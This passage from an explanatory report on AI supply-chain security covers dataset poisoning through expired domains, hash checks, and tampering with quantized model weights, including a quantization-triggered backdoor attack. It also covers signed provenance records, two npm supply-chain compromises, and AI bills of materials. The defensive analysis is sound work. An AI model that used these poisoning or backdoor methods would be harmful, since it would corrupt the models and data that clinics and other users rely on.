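Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions. Their publishers don't hand over the images themselves, often because copyright, privacy or cost prevents it. Each user downloads the images from the original websites, perhaps years after the publisher looked at them. By then the images may be different, even if the list is unchanged.

When a website owner stops paying for a domain name, anybody can buy it and put new pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues looked for expired domains in ten such datasets. At 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in each for $60 a year or less. That is about 40,000 of the 408 million images in LAION-400M. For $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, an older collection of celebrity faces. COYO-700M took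 nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could buy for less than $1,000.

To test what a buyer could do with such small percentages, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M (0.00025% of the total) and left the captions alone because an attacker can't edit those. A model trained on this copy misclassified the chosen target image in 60% of trials. Attacks meant to make a safety filter reject a particular innocent picture worked more than 90% of the time.

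They also bought six expired domains from each dataset and counted the visitors, returning only a "not found" error. They recorded more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, but found no sign that anyone had done this. In one dataset for which they still had the original images, they found a single domain where a new owner was serving different images, and that owner was using it to show advertisements.

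Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University, told Fast Company Middle East that finding the domains, buying them and preparing suitable material would probably be more trouble than it was worth to an attacker. The lack of known cases fits his view, although the search covered only two datasets. The effort an attack takes also matters less if the defense is easy, as it mostly is for new datasets.

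### What stored hashes fix and what they break

The publisher can guard against replaced images by storing a hash of each image when it compiles the list of URLs. The user's download program then hashes each file it receives and discards any that don't match. A new owner of an expired domain can still remove an image from the dataset but can't replace it.

A strict hash check rejects many harmless images. Websites often recompress or crop their images or upload sharper versions, and each change produces a new hash. Carlini and colleagues had kept the 3.3 million original images of Conceptual Captions 3M from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched the originals. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

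A text's hash can also change for trivial reasons. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) examined 396 cases in which a web page's hash had changed within a day. An AI judge found that only 34.3% of the changes would make a stored answer wrong. Many of the others were changes to page elements such as rotating banners and view counters.

Unlike an ordinary hash, a perceptual hash stays the same or nearly the same when an image changes slightly. *Dataset Collections* (2026) uses one to find duplicates among hundreds of thousands of medical scans, even when copies have been cropped or resampled. This works because nobody is trying to fool the hash. An attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so a publisher who wants protection against attackers needs a strict check, even though it will also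 reject images with harmless changes.

Hashes also help only if someone checks them against the downloaded files. Two of the ten datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, already came with hashes. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download programs for each and found that only one per dataset could verify the hashes.

### What dataset publishers do now

After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, the publishers of six datasets added SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program used for about three quarters of the downloads they observed, but users have to turn it on. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes.

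The best-documented case is LAION-5B, in which Stanford researchers found child sexual abuse material in 2023. LAION, the German nonprofit that publishes the dataset, had computed hashes of the images earlier that year because of work by Carlini and colleagues (LAION, 2024). The illegal images were already in the dataset when LAION computed the hashes, so they would have passed a hash check.

But the stored hashes also helped LAION clean up the dataset. After taking it down, LAION compared its hashes with more than 16 million from child-protection organizations and others from Stanford. It removed 2,236 links without anyone having to open an image, and released the result as Re-LAION-5B in August 2024. Without a record of what had been at each address, LAION would have had to download the images again, and many were probably no longer online.

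LAION still distributes links, and its *Questions, answered* page tells researchers to rebuild the images themselves and suggests img2dataset. The data remains popular, with 4,269 downloads in a month of one English-language version on LAION's Hugging Face page. The chain of custody starts later than a user might assume, because the links come from web pages collected up to September 2022 but the hashes date from early 2023. The hashes therefore can't be used to detect changes made in between. Carlini and colleagues found that 175 million images in LAION-400M had changed at least slightly within five months of its release.

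Other publishers have taken different routes:

- *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset whose publisher stores all the images itself. It can do this because it believes they are in the public domain, and it keeps about 25 million more from which to choose replacements.
- *ScatSpotter* (2024), a small dataset for detecting dog droppings, uses addresses computed from the content. If anybody changes the data, the address changes too, so a paper that cites the address identifies one exact version.
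- Incidents1M, a set of disaster pictures, is still a list of links. *Theia* (2026) describes a download program for it that rejects incomplete files and error pages, and replaces each dead link with another from the list.

Replacing dead links keeps a dataset at full size, but two teams that download it a year apart may train on different pictures. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports that only 76.1% of links still worked in a download from DataComp, another big list of image links. Only 39.6% produced a usable image, mostly because many of the other images were too small.

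US security agencies and their allies now recommend hash checks for training data, according to BABL AI's *NSA, CISA, and Allies Release Joint Guidance on Securing Data for AI*. They also advise publishers to download their data again regularly. This would remove dead links, but each download would set a new baseline for later hash checks. If the publisher hashes the new images without inspecting them, it may give a poisoned image a valid hash.

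All this is a good reason for B to prefer hospital C's actual files to any list of links. If B needs web images, it should keep its own copy with a manifest, so that at least its later models train on the same images as the first.

### Signed weights and the compressed files people run

Quantization causes a different problem, because it changes the file on purpose. A may sign its full-precision weights, but people who run models on their own computers usually download a smaller version that someone else made. The smaller file has a different hash, so A's signature doesn't cover it.

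The person who quantized a model can sign the new file, but the signature proves only who made the file. Someone who inserted a backdoor during quantization could sign the result just as validly. To connect the file to the original weights, someone has to repeat the quantization and check whether it produces the same file.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked how often an outsider could do that. They studied GGUF, a popular format for quantized models, and a widely used program called llama.cpp that produces it. With the letters slightly changed, they describe the conversion as

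*Q* = *T*(*W*, *R*, *I*, *M*; *E*)

where *Q* is the quantized file, *T* is the conversion, and the inputs are:

- *W*, the full-precision weights
- *R*, the recipe, which sets the precision for each part of the model
- *I*, the "importance matrix", a file of statistics about which weights matter most when the model reads sample text
- *M*, everything else in the file, such as the template for laying out a conversation
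- *E*, the environment, meaning the version of the program, the compiler that built it, the type of processor and the arithmetic settings

*E* makes a difference because processors can round the same calculation differently. The program divides the weights into small blocks and searches for the scale that best reproduces each block's original weights. It then stores each weight as a small whole number, which the model later multiplies by the block's scale. Some processors calculate *a* × *b* + *c* in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. To three significant figures, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 comes to 0.0001 in one operation. In two operations it comes to 0, because the processor first rounds 1.0201 to 1.02. A difference this small can make the search choose another scale, which changes the stored numbers. When Liu and Tsai ran the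 same conversion on two common types of computer, the results differed for three of the four formats they tried.

### What the study of 198 repositories found

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained no weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. For each, they searched the header of one typical file and the model card (the written description) for the four things an outsider would need: the original weights, the program's version, the importance matrix if there was one, and the build environment.

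| What an outsider could find | Repositories, out of 198 |
|---|---|
| Original weights and any importance matrix | 148 |
| The same, if the repository itself must contain the weights | 111 |
| Version of llama.cpp, stated on the model card | 19 |
| Full build environment | 0 |

So none of the 198 passed. The figure of 148 is an upper limit because it counts the parent model's weights as the original for a fine-tuned model.

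Liu and Tsai stress that the zero measures what publishers disclose, not whether the files could be reproduced. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so even a conscientious publisher would fail that part of the test unless it wrote the details on the model card.

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories, all belonging to one publisher, who discloses more than most. Using only the information on the model cards, they reproduced one file exactly. For the others, the cards omitted the rounding setting, and a label such as "Q4_K_M" didn't show that the publisher had kept some parts of the model at higher precision. Once they supplied both details, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on a standard PC processor, and five of eight on an Apple computer. They compared only the weights, leaving out the descriptive data, where the program records local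 file names.

The file that never matched came from an older version of llama.cpp, whose compiled code depends on the processor it is built on. Liu and Tsai tried six setups, and in the best one only 170 of the file's 339 tensors (blocks of weights) were identical.

The importance matrix was another obstacle. For one model, recomputing it with the publisher's weights, sample text and program version reproduced none of the 186 sets of statistics exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, but using the new matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A publisher therefore has to release the matrix itself and include its hash in the manifest.

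### Why a near match is not enough

If honest conversions can differ, a buyer might accept a file that is nearly the same as its own. Liu and Tsai tested how much an attacker could hide this way. About 0.2% of the weights differed between two honest conversions of a model with 1.5 billion weights, usually by very little. Random tampering tends to make bigger changes, so a statistical test can often spot it. But a test that allows for all the honest differences they measured would also miss up to about two million small random edits.

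Deliberate edits are worse because an attacker can choose the ones that matter. Liu and Tsai made small changes to the numbers for a single word and got the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their statistical tests detected the changes. The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

Spot checks don't help much either. If an attacker has altered *m* of a file's *N* blocks and a checker recomputes *k* blocks chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one altered block is roughly 1 − *e*^(−*km*/*N*). A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If 100 are altered, the checker needs to recompute about 810,000 blocks for a 95% chance of finding one. If only one is altered, the same chance requires recomputing 95% of the file, which saves little over recomputing all of it.

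### Re-derivation and reproducible builds

Software developers dealt with a similar problem through reproducible builds. A program's source code may be public, but users run a compiled version and have to trust whoever compiled it. Reproducible-build projects remove or record everything that makes two compilations differ, such as dates and folder names, so an outsider can compile the program again and compare hashes. More than 96% of the packages in a recent release of Debian, a Linux-based operating system, pass this test.

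Liu and Tsai propose the same for quantized models. Whoever converts the model would sign a manifest listing the hash of the original weights, the recipe, the importance matrix, the other contents and the environment. Independent volunteers would repeat the conversion and report in a tamper-evident public log whether their result matched. Most users would only have to look up the result.

When llama.cpp was built with single-step rounding turned off, each of the four tested formats came out the same on both types of computer. The model's score for predicting text worsened by 0.06%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In July 2026, a developer proposed making this setting the default, but the proposal was still open in September.

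Re-derivation works here because repeating quantization, unlike repeating training, can produce the same output. In the medical notes app, B can check the data up to the start of training and the weights from the end of it by matching hashes, and can check the conversion for the clinic's server by re-derivation. B has to rely on other evidence for the training itself.

Re-derivation also can't show whether A's weights were safe to begin with. If they contain a backdoor, an honest conversion will reproduce it, and every volunteer will report a match. Liu and Tsai point to a published attack called Mind the Gap, in which the attacker prepares full-precision weights so that the malicious behavior appears only after quantization. Liu and Tsai's first attempt to run it on a small model failed, so it may be harder to carry out than it sounds. B should still do its final check on the quantized file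 that the clinic will use, because tests of A's original weights could miss the attack.

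## Signed provenance records and what they prove

Hash checks don't cover training, so a buyer usually has to rely on provenance records for that step. Software developers already have standard formats for these records, but two attacks in 2026 showed that a valid record may prove little.

### How software provenance works

Suppose B fine-tunes A's base model on a cloud company's training service, and a clinic wants to know how B made the finished model. The training service can write a record of the job and sign it. The open-source projects in-toto, Sigstore and SLSA deal with the record's format, its signature and the trustworthiness of the service, respectively.

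An in-toto statement starts with its subject, the artifact's name and hash. The predicate type then identifies the kind of claim, and the predicate is the claim itself. In a provenance statement, the predicate describes how the artifact was made. If someone attaches the statement to a different file, the file's hash won't match the one in the subject.

Sigstore reduces the danger of stolen keys by normally avoiding long-lived private keys, which a thief could use for years. The training service obtains a temporary token that identifies the job, for example as the release job of B's notes project. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that links a new signing key to that identity for a few minutes. The service signs the statement and discards the key, and the signature is recorded in a public log that nobody can edit undetected. The clinic can confirm which job signed the record,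 and B can search the log for signatures it didn't expect.

A signature is only as good as the platform that makes it. SLSA's *Build* page therefore grades build platforms, the systems that turn source code into finished software:

| Build level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record shows how the producer made the package | Against mistakes only, since a forger can easily fake the record |
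| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the record | Against tampering after the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates jobs from one another and keeps its signing secrets away from them | Against tampering during the build |

Level 2 stops a common attack in which someone publishes an impostor package and hopes that developers install it by mistake, because the attacker can't produce a signed record from the real project. But a developer who can influence the job may still be able to compromise the result, so the buyer has to trust every such developer until Level 3, where the buyer trusts the platform instead.

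The record identifies the platform, but the signature doesn't include the level. Under SLSA, that identifier alone is meant to determine the level, so a buyer has to look up which level the platform has achieved.

### A simplified record for a model

A signed record can mix facts that the platform observed with claims that its customer merely typed in. Here is an invented record for B's fine-tuning job, in simplified form:

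| Entry | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Notes model, version 3, with its hash | Observed, and the clinic can recompute the hash |
| Platform | The cloud company's training service | Established by the signature |
| Job request | B's training script, version 12, and its settings | Observed, but B chose them |
| Files used | Hashes of A's base weights and of C's and D's notes | Observed for files the platform fetched, but the list may be incomplete |
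| Time | 2 June, 09:14 to 17:40 | Observed |
| Consent | All patients agreed | Asserted by B |
| Screening | No poisoned notes found | Asserted by B, unless the platform ran the screening |
| Intended use | Adult outpatient clinics | Asserted by B |

The last three entries aren't standard fields, but SLSA's format lets suppliers add their own. The signature protects all eight entries against later changes, but it doesn't show that B's assertions are true. For example, a careful platform could sign the statement "B told us that all patients agreed", which would be accurate even if no patient had agreed.

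SLSA classifies the standard entries that B chooses in its job request as untrusted "external parameters", so the clinic has to compare them with what it expected. The clinic doesn't need to check the entries that the platform chooses, such as the type of processor, because it already trusts the platform.

The files used are dependencies, and SLSA requires only a "best effort" list of them, even at Level 3. If B's script downloads another 2,000 notes from B's own server during the job, they may be missing from the record. A platform can prevent this by blocking the job's network access and supplying only the listed files.

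"Observed" also means less at Level 2 than at Level 3, because a Level 2 job may be able to interfere with the platform and so influence what the platform observes.

### The TanStack compromise

On May 11, 2026, an attacker exploited this weakness at TanStack, an open-source project that makes components for websites. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) counts 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, published between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. These versions stole passwords and access keys from the computers that installed them and used those credentials to spread to other packages the victims maintained.

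By the end of the day, security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, had found 373 malicious versions of 169 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. One of the packages was the official software for connecting products to Mistral AI's models. Grafana Labs' *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* reports that the attack reached its systems the same day, although investigators found no evidence that anyone had altered the code the company delivers to users.

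The attacker published malicious TanStack packages without needing a developer's password. Code submitted by an outsider ran inside the project's automated build system and left altered files in storage that other jobs shared. When the project's genuine release job later loaded those files, code in them captured the job's temporary credential and used it to publish the packages.

The attestations on those packages were cryptographically valid. They listed the correct project, release process and branch (the line of development TanStack uses for its releases). According to SLSA, nobody could have distinguished them from the attestations on genuine packages.

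### Why accounts differ on Level 3

Unit 42 says this worm is the first one documented to have published npm packages with valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance. The SLSA project objects that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. Both accept that the signatures were valid but disagree about which level the build platform meets.

A Level 3 platform must prevent a job from planting files in storage that another job uses, accessing signing secrets, or influencing the environment of the next job. The TanStack attack broke all three rules. Level 2 requires only a hosted platform that signs its records.

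SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but its claim that a Level 3 platform would have blocked this route is true almost by definition, because Level 3 requires that route to be closed. A buyer still has to find out whether a platform that advertises Level 3 really isolates its jobs.

Even genuine isolation wouldn't have corrected the setting that let an outsider's code run. SLSA says such settings are outside its scope and can lead to other attacks, such as the theft of publishing credentials. On GitHub, where TanStack and many other projects keep their code and run their builds, developers reach Level 3 by using a shared release process instead of writing their own. This reduces the number of people a buyer must trust, but the buyer must still trust whoever controls the shared process.

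Requiring packages to come from the expected project and release process would not have protected buyers, because the malicious packages came from both. A better clue was that the two release jobs had failed. TanStack's own tests detected a problem, but the attacker had already used the stolen credential to publish the packages. According to SLSA, an alert for packages published by failed jobs would have revealed the attack within minutes. The usual verification tools don't check whether the release job failed.

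Independent rebuilding would also have revealed the tampering. A volunteer who built TanStack's code on a separate system wouldn't have loaded the altered files, so the result would have differed from the published package.

### The Red Hat compromise

On June 1, an attacker published malicious versions of at least 32 packages from Red Hat, a business software company. Unit 42 traces the attack to an employee's compromised GitHub account and says that Red Hat's pipeline built the packages. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) gives a more detailed reconstruction, in which Red Hat's genuine release process never ran.

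According to BoostSecurity, the attacker used the account to create temporary branches, each containing a counterfeit release process, and deleted them within about a minute. Red Hat's main branch required a review of every change, and the attacker did not get past this requirement. But npm accepted the packages because the counterfeit matched the project and file name it checked. BoostSecurity could not see Red Hat's npm settings, so it inferred what npm checked from the attack's success.

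Level 3 probably wouldn't have helped by itself, because the attacker supplied malicious code and instructions before the build began. SLSA lists compromised credentials among the threats that Level 3 addresses, but the protection is against tampering with a build in progress. A Level 3 platform would have isolated the job, kept its signing secrets safe and recorded the build accurately, but the build would still have been malicious.

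Unlike the TanStack attestations, these contained a visible warning, because they included the name of the temporary branch. The entry is still in Sigstore's public log. A buyer who accepted only releases from the protected main branch would have rejected the packages, but buyers typically check only that a package has provenance from the expected project.

The attacker avoided review, so a buyer who required evidence about the source code as well as the build record would have had a reason to refuse the packages. SLSA has a separate Source Track for this evidence, which records whether a project's branch protection was active, whether changes met its review requirements and who was involved. Level 3 of the track requires projects to enforce such controls continuously.

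BoostSecurity also points to a new npm option that holds each release until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. This would have stopped the automated publishing, but projects have to turn it on, and BoostSecurity expects few to do so.

### What counts as source, build and dependency for a model

In ordinary software, the source is the code people write, the build converts it into a program, and the dependencies are other packages the program needs. For B's notes model, the source is the training script and its settings, and the build is the fine-tuning run. The dependencies are A's base weights, the hospitals' notes and the software libraries.

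This fits SLSA's format, but most of the app's behavior comes from A's weights and the hospitals' notes, not from B's script, which may be a few hundred lines long and much like anyone else's. The weights and notes are dependencies, and SLSA allows the list of dependencies to be incomplete.

B can reduce the problem by identifying every dataset and the base model in its job request. At Level 3 the request must be complete, meaning the customer has no other way to influence the job. The platform can fetch each item, record its hash and refuse anything else.

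B's record also covers only B's step. If A publishes nothing about its training, the clinic learns the hash of the file B started from, but not how A produced that file.

### Why training is hard to repeat

An independent rebuild would have exposed the TanStack packages, but B can't easily offer the clinic the same check, because two runs of the same training process usually produce different weights even when neither has been tampered with.

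As with quantization, one cause is rounding, which makes the total depend on the order in which a computer adds numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

Training spreads enormous numbers of such additions over thousands of small processors, which don't always finish in the same order. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a tiny early difference affects everything that follows. Random choices, such as the order of the notes, have the same effect unless the developer records them.

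Engineers can force a fixed order, but this often slows training, and repeating the run may also require the same type of hardware and software versions. For a large base model, cost is the bigger obstacle because a second run costs about as much as the first. Re-derivation is therefore rarely an option for training, and the clinic will normally have to trust whoever observed the run, unless B can supply a cryptographic proof of it.

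### Why a complete record may not explain behavior

Suppose B's record is complete. It lists A's weights, 50,000 notes each from C and D, the script and every setting, all observed by a Level 3 platform. A month later, the app starts leaving out allergies.

With an ordinary program, an engineer can read the source code and often find the line at fault. B's record narrows the possible causes but doesn't show which notes taught the model this behavior, or whether the fault was already in A's weights. SLSA has a similar limit for software, where isolation shows that the platform converted the source code faithfully but not that the code's author meant well.

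Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes a formal rule to stop people from reading too much into such evidence. Each source of evidence gets a list of the properties it is able to establish. With *e* for one item of evidence, the rule is:

Trusted(*e*) = Claimed(*e*) ∩ Capable(source of *e*)

The symbol ∩ means that only properties on both lists count. The evidence is sufficient for a decision if the passing items' trusted properties together include every property the decision requires, and no other item contradicts them.

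Suppose the clinic requires known inputs, unaltered weights and accurate doses. The training service's attestation can establish the inputs, and a hash check can establish that the weights are unaltered. If B adds a line to the attestation saying that the doses are accurate, the rule excludes it because a training service has no way of knowing that, so the clinic still needs to test the doses. Koch also requires the test to be of the exact version in use, so a good result for A's base model wouldn't count.

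Koch's framework is a design for engineering approvals, and its software tests show only that it follows its own rules. Someone also has to list what each source can establish, which is fairly easy for a hash check but much harder for a medical benchmark, where experts may disagree about what a good score means.

A small clinic is unlikely to examine attestations itself. SLSA suggests that a trusted verifier could examine them all and publish one signed summary for everyone else to check. This would save a great deal of work, but the clinic would depend on the verifier's judgment.

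### Model signing and attested hardware

OpenSSF's model-signing format applies some of these software tools to weights. It lists the file hashes in an in-toto statement, which B can sign with a Sigstore identity, its own key or a company certificate. The signature doesn't cover the origin of the training data or the model's later outputs, as Sharif (2026) points out in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*.

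Attested hardware could provide stronger evidence about the training run. Some processors contain a private key that ordinary software on the machine can't read. When a protected job starts, the processor hashes the software it loads and uses the key to sign the hash, together with a fresh random number from whoever requested the report. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report. An auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of the approved training program.

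To connect the data to the weights, the approved program would hash the notes as it reads them and the weights when it finishes. The processor would then sign both hashes. An auditor could conclude, without repeating the run, that this program produced these weights from these notes.

The auditor would need to trust the cloud company less, because its staff could no longer change the program unnoticed, but would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. A large job runs on many processors, so the evidence has to cover all of them and the connections between them. Someone with physical access to a machine may also be able to extract its key. Attested hardware can't correct bad data, such as the missing "null" in hospital C's notes.

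### The IETF lifecycle draft

Sharif's paper is a draft submitted to the IETF, which develops many of the Internet's technical standards. It proposes five signed records, covering the training data, the weights, the quantized version, the deployment (the copy that users reach) and every output. Each contains the hash of the record before it, so an auditor could trace a single output, such as a medical note, back to the training data.

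The three AI scribes that Fox and colleagues tested had no version identifiers, so the record that the draft attaches to each output would be an improvement. Every note would come with the model's version, the hash of its weights and the time. If B signed truthfully, the clinic could see immediately that B had changed the model.

The draft is weaker on the step from data to weights. B signs a record of its dataset, then a record of its weights that includes the first record's hash. But the draft doesn't require evidence that B trained those weights on that dataset. It includes a hardware attestation for the deployed model but not for the training run. B could describe one dataset and train on another, and every signature would still be valid.

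The dataset record also has fields for whether all the data is licensed and how many documents a poison screening flagged. B or its contractor would fill these in, so they belong with the asserted claims.

For quantized models, the draft has the converter report how far each layer's weights differ from the originals, and recommends rejecting a file if the differences exceed a set limit. This check could catch crude tampering but would probably miss edits as small as those Liu and Tsai made.

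The draft is one company's proposal, not a standard. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and this one expired on October 2, 2026, still in its first version. The *VAP Framework* (2026), another individual IETF draft, is meant to coordinate existing IETF work on attestation and supply-chain records and defines no new protocols.

### What an AI bill of materials contains

A provenance record describes how one item was made. An AI bill of materials is a structured list of the models, datasets and software in a whole product. The idea comes from the software bill of materials, which many firms already use to find which of their products contain a faulty component.

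In 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its G7 partners published guidance called *SBOM for AI: Minimum Elements*. It has 48 fields, according to *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a June memo from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. Some fields could identify a component in a fairly standard way. Others, such as those for a product's security controls and the properties of a model's inputs and outputs, are so open-ended that two suppliers might fill them in quite differently.

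The guidance also states that its minimum elements are not mandatory. Friedman and Leiserson reasonably object that an optional list can't serve as a minimum. Friedman led the US government's earlier work on software bills of materials, so he is not neutral, but he has seen what it takes to get firms to agree on a format.

Their own starting list is shorter, with 12 fields for datasets and nine for models, on top of a full list of the product's software. B's entries for some of these fields might look like this:

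| Field | A's base model and its training data | Hospital C's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Organization A | Hospital C |
| Version | 4.1 | Release of 1 March |
| Hash | Published by A | In C's signed manifest |
| License | A's commercial terms | C's agreement with B |
| Original sources of the data | Unknown, not disclosed by A | Consultations on 12 wards |
| Parent model or dataset | Unknown, not disclosed by A | C's patient records system |
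| Processing history | Unknown, not disclosed by A | Export, then removal of names |

Friedman and Leiserson want suppliers to record these gaps as "known unknowns" instead of leaving the fields out. They acknowledge that many of the largest developers treat their training data as a trade secret, so the most widely used models will often have the most gaps. An explicit "unknown" still helps a clinic choosing between two scribes, and it shows every customer what A has not disclosed.

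### What the IST memo proposes

Friedman and Leiserson see a risk in starting with only the format or only the legal requirement. If experts design a format that no customer asks for, it may go unused. If governments demand bills of materials before anyone agrees on their contents, suppliers will have to describe the same product differently for each customer, and will probably lobby against the rule.

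So they propose working on both at once. A group of developers, customers, security specialists and officials would agree on the minimum fields. Meanwhile, government contracts would require suppliers to keep their own inventory of models, datasets and software, in any format that lets them quickly assess a newly discovered problem. The payment card industry's security standard already requires an inventory of software components without prescribing its format.

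Customers don't see a supplier's internal inventory, so they have to take the supplier's word that it exists and is good enough. The memo admits this weakness and suggests relying on contract law, penalties for false claims and perhaps outside certification.

The memo's model legislation would give an official 540 days to finalize the fields and another 180 days to require bills of materials in new contracts. B might replace its base model several times in those 720 days, about two years, so the interim requirement to keep an inventory may matter more than the eventual format.

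### What an inventory cannot verify

On May 12, a firm with a good inventory could have searched it for the 84 malicious versions from the TanStack attack and found the affected products in minutes. While the attack was under way, though, the same inventory would have shown those versions as ordinary packages from a well-known project with valid signatures.

An inventory can also be incomplete. If B leaves hospital D's notes off the list, an auditor can't detect the omission from the remaining entries, but could compare the inventory with the training service's provenance record, which should include the hash of every file the service supplied to the job. Koch describes another approach, a program called kBs-aibom that builds the inventory from a running system. It labels each detail as declared, inferred or unresolved, so readers can at least see which entries rely on someone's statement.

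A customer can check some entries directly. The clinic can recompute the hash of B's model if it has the file, and can ask hospital C whether the agreement with B exists. It can't check the original sources of A's training data, so it couldn't tell whether an entry in that field was true, however confidently it was worded.

Friedman and Leiserson also warn that a bill of materials lists what a product contains but doesn't record how it behaves at a given moment. Many AI products fetch information or call outside tools as they run. If B's app looks up drug interactions in an online database, the bill of materials can list the database and its supplier, but not the entry the app retrieved for a particular patient.

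## Known-shipper programs and what they show about trusted suppliers

Many entries in a provenance record are only as reliable as the supplier that wrote them. A buyer might therefore vet the supplier once and then accept its files with fewer checks. US airlines have accepted cargo this way since before 2001, and government auditors have documented the results.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the US agency responsible for aviation security, runs two cargo programs that people often confuse. The Known Shipper program vets the sender. The Certified Cargo Screening Program moves physical screening from the airport to sites run by shippers and forwarders. Forwarders combine packages from many shippers and deliver them to airlines.

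| | Known Shipper | Certified Cargo Screening |
|---|---|---|
| What someone examines | The sender's identity and history | The cargo, before it reaches the airport |
| What the airline then relies on | The sender's good name | The site's screening, plus seals and custody up to the aircraft |
| A danger that remains | A trusted sender ships a bomb, knowingly or not | The site screens badly, or someone tampers with the cargo afterward |

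### When knowing the sender counted as screening

Before September 2001, forwarders could accept packages from unknown senders for passenger flights if the forwarder or the airline screened them. After the September 11 attacks, new security directives barred such packages from passenger aircraft. Congress also passed a law requiring the screening of everything aboard those aircraft, including cargo. TSA's chief counsel held that screening could include more than inspection, and TSA took the position that identifying a package as coming from a known shipper was enough.

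*Aviation Security* (2005), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found several weaknesses in this arrangement. Each airline and forwarder had originally kept its own list of known shippers, so a firm that one airline had vetted was unknown to the others. In 2004 TSA set up a shared database. When an airline entered a shipper's name, the database returned an identification number if the shipper was known, or a warning if the name was on a list of restricted parties.

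Participation was voluntary, and by May 2005 the database held about 400,000 of an estimated 1.5 million shippers. GAO concluded that the information in it might not be reliable. For security reasons, GAO left the specific problems out of the public version of its audit, but it warned there that the eligibility rules might not stop terrorists from becoming known shippers. Local TSA officials and groups representing airlines and pilots told the auditors that the program was not a sufficient safeguard by itself.

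TSA required airlines to inspect some cargo at random but exempted types it considered low-risk. At four of the 12 airports they visited, the auditors saw airlines loading and unloading a considerable amount of exempt cargo. TSA inspectors checking whether airlines and forwarders followed the rules recorded 4,343 violations in 36,635 inspections over about two years. The agency had not decided what level of compliance was acceptable, so it had no standard for judging these results.

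In 2007 Congress stopped TSA from counting a shipper's known status as screening. The 9/11 Commission Act required TSA to establish a system for physically screening half of all cargo on passenger aircraft by February 2009 and all of it by August 2010. The methods listed in the U.S. Code include X-rays, explosives detection equipment, trained dogs, and a physical search combined with a check of the cargo list. TSA may approve other methods, but verifying a shipper's identity doesn't qualify by itself, even if the shipper is in the known shipper database.

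The law still allows TSA to vet shippers. It only bars the agency from recording a fact about the shipper as a fact about the package. B could adopt the same rule for the notes app and never enter "hospital C is an approved supplier" in the space for test results.

### Moving the screening to the shipper's site

TSA concluded that airlines could not screen everything at the airport without severe delays. Space was short, and large aircraft carry much of their cargo on pallets or in containers packed with many firms' goods. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2010) reports that TSA had approved no machine for screening a loaded pallet or container. Someone would normally have to take apart any pallet that arrived unscreened.

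Certified Cargo Screening avoids this by letting companies screen goods before they are combined. A drug company, for example, can have a trained employee search each box during packing, then close it with a tamper-evident seal. The company or its forwarder must keep the box secure on the way to the airport, where the airline can load it without screening it again. Drug companies were among the most interested in joining, since opening a finished package can ruin the product.

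To join, a site must pass a review of its buildings, staff, procedures and computer security by TSA or an approved outside firm. Certain employees need a government security check, and the site must apply for recertification every 36 months. The airline remains responsible for ensuring that all domestic cargo on its passenger flights has been screened, whoever does the screening.

Since mid-2021, international aviation standards have called for screening or other security controls for cargo on international all-cargo flights, not just passenger flights. In August 2023, TSA's *Opening of Opportunity for Shippers To Register as Certified Cargo Screening Facilities* (2023) invited more shippers to apply, which TSA presented as a way to bring them into the secure supply chain. According to the notice, each applicant undergoes an assessment at its own premises. For 36 months after TSA approves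 it in writing, a shipper can hand cargo directly to an aircraft operator without further screening.

This is a much better model for an upstream check than the Known Shipper database, because somebody examines the goods when they are easiest to examine. For the same reason, it is better to read hospital C's notes before B mixes them with hospital D's. However, the 2010 audit found that the program was hard to run well.

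### Problems at the certified sites

Few shippers joined the program. TSA wanted shippers and independent screening sites to screen about a third of the cargo, forwarders another third, and airlines the rest. In March 2010, five months before the deadline, shippers and independent sites were screening 2%, while forwarders had reached 32%.

GAO attributes the shortfall partly to money. The rules at the time let airlines choose what to screen, so they could skip difficult pallets, and most screened for free because business was slow and they wanted to keep their customers. Shippers therefore had little reason to pay for their own screening. TSA estimated that the program would cost the industry about $2.2 billion over ten years, and small forwarders probably couldn't afford the equipment and training. AI buyers could create the same problem if they check every dataset at their own expense and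 pay careful and careless vendors the same price.

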